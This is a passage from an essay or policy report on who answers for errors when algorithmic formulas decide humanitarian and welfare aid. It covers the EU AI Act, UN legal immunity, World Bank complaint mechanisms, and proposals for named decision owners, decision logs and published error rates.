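| Steps to improve staff's knowledge of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model counts as AI |

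The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are not final, so the Commission's view of the borderline cases could still change.

The Act therefore gives the most protection against an error that affects one family and almost none against an error like Malawi's in 2016, which affected millions. This makes some sense, because a family can contest a fact about its own income, whereas choosing a trigger is more like setting a budget, for which a government answers to parliament. But Malawian farmers can't vote out a European agency. The agency's funder could address this by writing the Act's duties into the grant agreement.

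### Why a refugee usually can't sue

The AI Act has no general exemption for the UN. The exemption for international organisations in the European Commission's *Recital 22* concerns cooperation on law enforcement and justice. WFP has its headquarters in Rome, so on a literal reading it could be a deployer in the EU. In practice, though, no Italian court or regulator could enforce the Act's duties against it.

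Section 2 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN and its property from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives its immunity. This covers UNHCR, which is part of the UN. A refugee whom UNHCR wrongly drops from an aid list can't sue it in a national court for the missed food. The refugee can't sue the staff member either, because Section 18 protects officials for what they do in their official role. The UN's archives are also inviolable, so a court can't order UNHCR to hand over the refugee's score or the record behind it.

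The convention was supposed to balance this immunity. Under Section 20, the Secretary-General must waive a staff member's immunity if the immunity would block justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the UN. Section 29 requires the UN to provide a way to settle disputes "of a private law character", such as contract and injury claims, but the UN itself decides which disputes qualify.

Scientists traced Haiti's 2010 cholera outbreak, which killed about 10,000 people, to a UN peacekeeping base. When victims claimed compensation, the UN replied in 2013 that it could not receive the claims because they would involve reviewing political and policy matters. In 2016 a US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity, even though the UN had offered the victims no other way to bring their case. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, called its position on Haiti "morally unconscionable". The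 European Court of Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion to the US court in 2013, in a case brought by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica. A refugee's claim looks even weaker than the Haitians', since the UN could easily describe a decision about who gets food as policy.

A refugee can complain inside the agency, through a help desk, a hotline or a protection officer. UNHCR's inspector general investigates misconduct, such as a staff member selling places on a list, but an honest mistake in a formula isn't misconduct. The UN's employment tribunals hear cases from staff, not from people who receive aid. Under UNHCR's standards for deciding who is a refugee, a different officer should hear an appeal. Losing food aid can be just as serious, so people who lose it should have at least the same right to an appeal before a different officer.

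The CHS Alliance, which checks aid organisations against a common standard, reported in its *Humanitarian Accountability Report* (2022) that handling complaints was their weakest area. Most of those organisations are charities, so the finding is only indirect evidence about UNHCR and WFP.

There is a good case for some immunity, because UN agencies work in countries where a government or armed group controls the courts. A hostile judge could freeze the food budget or jail staff over whom they feed. That is a reason to keep cases out of local courts, but not a reason for the UN to avoid setting up an independent appeal of its own. It already has one for people who say they were wrongly placed on its Al-Qaida sanctions list, whose requests for removal are reviewed by an ombudsperson the Security Council created in 2009. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect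 unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council. The office handles only a few cases a year, so a version for food aid would need many more staff and simpler procedures.

### What the World Bank's complaint bodies can do

The World Bank also pays for many targeting systems, including Jordan's. Its board created the Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear complaints from people who believe a Bank-funded project has harmed them. At least two people with a shared concern must bring the complaint, after raising it with the Bank's management. The Panel then examines whether the Bank broke its own policies and reports to the board.

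That last step makes it less useful to a refused family. If Jordan's aid fund rejects a family because of a car the family no longer owns, the fund made the mistake, and the Panel has no power to judge the fund or order it to pay. A group of families might have a case if they could show that the Bank approved the system without the safeguards its policies require. A successful complaint could improve the rules for everyone, but not in time to help a family pay this month's rent. Reforms in 2020 added mediation, which can happen only if the government agrees to take part.

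The Bank's Grievance Redress Service, which began in 2015, is easier to use. It takes complaints about current projects and passes them to the staff responsible, who can press the government to fix a problem. But it is part of the Bank's management, and it can't overrule the aid fund either.

Suing the World Bank is slightly more realistic than suing the UN. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's arm for lending to companies, does not have absolute immunity under the general US law on international organisations. The Indian fishermen and farmers who brought the case still lost, because lower courts found that it was mainly about conduct in India. A family in Amman that was refused cash would face the same obstacle.

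### Five organisations and one lost grant

Even without immunity, it can be hard to tell whom to blame. Suppose a widow loses her monthly grant because the formula counts wages her husband earned before he died, and five organisations contributed to the decision.

| Organisation | What it did | How it can point to another |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Cut the budget by a third | It didn't choose which families to drop |
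| Model builder | Gave wages a large weight | It only supplied scores, and the agency set the cut-off |
| Agency | Stopped the grant | It followed the formula and used the government's data |
| Government | Left the husband on its wage register | It never asked anyone to use the register for this |
| Local partner | Didn't visit her home | Its contract paid for 200 visits, and she wasn't on the list |

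Every excuse in the table can be true while the widow still has no money. Some version of this problem appears in the cases from Malawi, Jordan and Bangladesh. African Risk Capacity and Malawi's government had chosen the wrong maize together, and UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists that Bangladesh sent to Myanmar.

Under the amendment to the AI Act in the Official Journal of the European Union, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Most suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement. If another organisation changes a system enough to become its new provider, the original provider must generally disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. Neither rule covers a donor's budget cut or a local partner's missed visit.

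### What a named owner, a log and an error rate would change

A named decision owner is one person who answers for the decision, whoever supplied the data. The owner should be able to restore the grant, so in the widow's case it should be a manager at the agency. The manager can pay her first and argue with the government about its register afterwards. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It asks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a rule for when to step in, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happened.

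A decision log would show which of the five excuses matter. For each family, it should record the version of the formula, the date of each piece of data, the score, the cut-off, and any override with the reason. A separate entry for the cut-off should record the budget behind it and who approved it. The automatic logs that the AI Act requires may show that the software ran correctly without recording why the cut-off was 119 dinars rather than 130.

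Six months is also too short a minimum for keeping the log. Malawi's insurance money arrived eight months after the insurer had planned to pay, and the dispute over consent in the Rohingya camps became public three years after registration began. An agency should keep the log until the deadline for appeals, and then for as long as an appeal takes.

A published error rate would show problems that no single case file can. It is most useful when the agency breaks down the errors by cause, as in this example with 1,000 poor families and 400 grants.

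| Why poor families got nothing | Families | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| There were only 400 grants | 600 | Donor |
| Better-off families received 120 of them | 120 | Agency and model builder |
| Selected families had no identity card or working phone | 40 | Local partner and payment company |

The overall exclusion error is 76%, and even a perfect formula would lower it only to 64%. This table would make it harder for donors to blame the software for a shortage of money. The agency would also have to explain the 120 misdirected grants, which it could otherwise attribute to the shortage.

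### Who has adopted them, and what they cost

None of the agencies in these cases appears to have adopted all three measures by late 2026, though some have adopted parts of them. African Risk Capacity now has written principles and a deadline for droughts its model misses. The economists who worked on Togo's programme published detailed error rates. Outside humanitarian aid, under Britain's standard for recording government algorithms, departments are supposed to give the role of the senior person responsible for each tool.

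Togo's openness about its errors also shows why other agencies may hesitate to publish theirs. Nowak calls Togo's method the best published machine targeting, then uses its error rate as evidence that machines have done little better than biased people. A programme that never measures its errors avoids such criticism. Donors could remove this advantage by requiring every programme they fund to report an error rate calculated in the same way.

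Agencies also object to the cost. Measuring errors means visiting a random sample of applicants and recording what they consume. If each visit costs $50, 600 visits cost $30,000, or 0.3% of a $10 million programme. If 200 of the 600 families visited are poor, the margin of error on an exclusion rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem. The same survey would take 30% of a $100,000 programme's budget, which is too much, so small programmes that use the same formula should share one survey. The log is cheaper because software can fill in most of it. Explaining 1,000 overrides at five minutes each takes about 83 hours.

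A stronger objection is that accountability procedures can delay aid, as African Risk Capacity's checks on spending plans did. But logging a decision doesn't delay it, and an error survey takes place after the payment. A named owner can sign off on a flood trigger before the season starts, so the money is still released as soon as the river forecast reaches the trigger. When an agency wants to remove a family from a list, a short delay helps the family.

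Naming people has risks. In a camp where armed groups operate, publishing the name of the person who decides on rations could get that person killed. The agency can give families a role and a case number, and keep the name on file for an independent reviewer. A named manager may also become too cautious to make exceptions, as the Polish clerks did. The agency could reduce that caution by requiring a reason for upholding a refusal as well as for reversing one.
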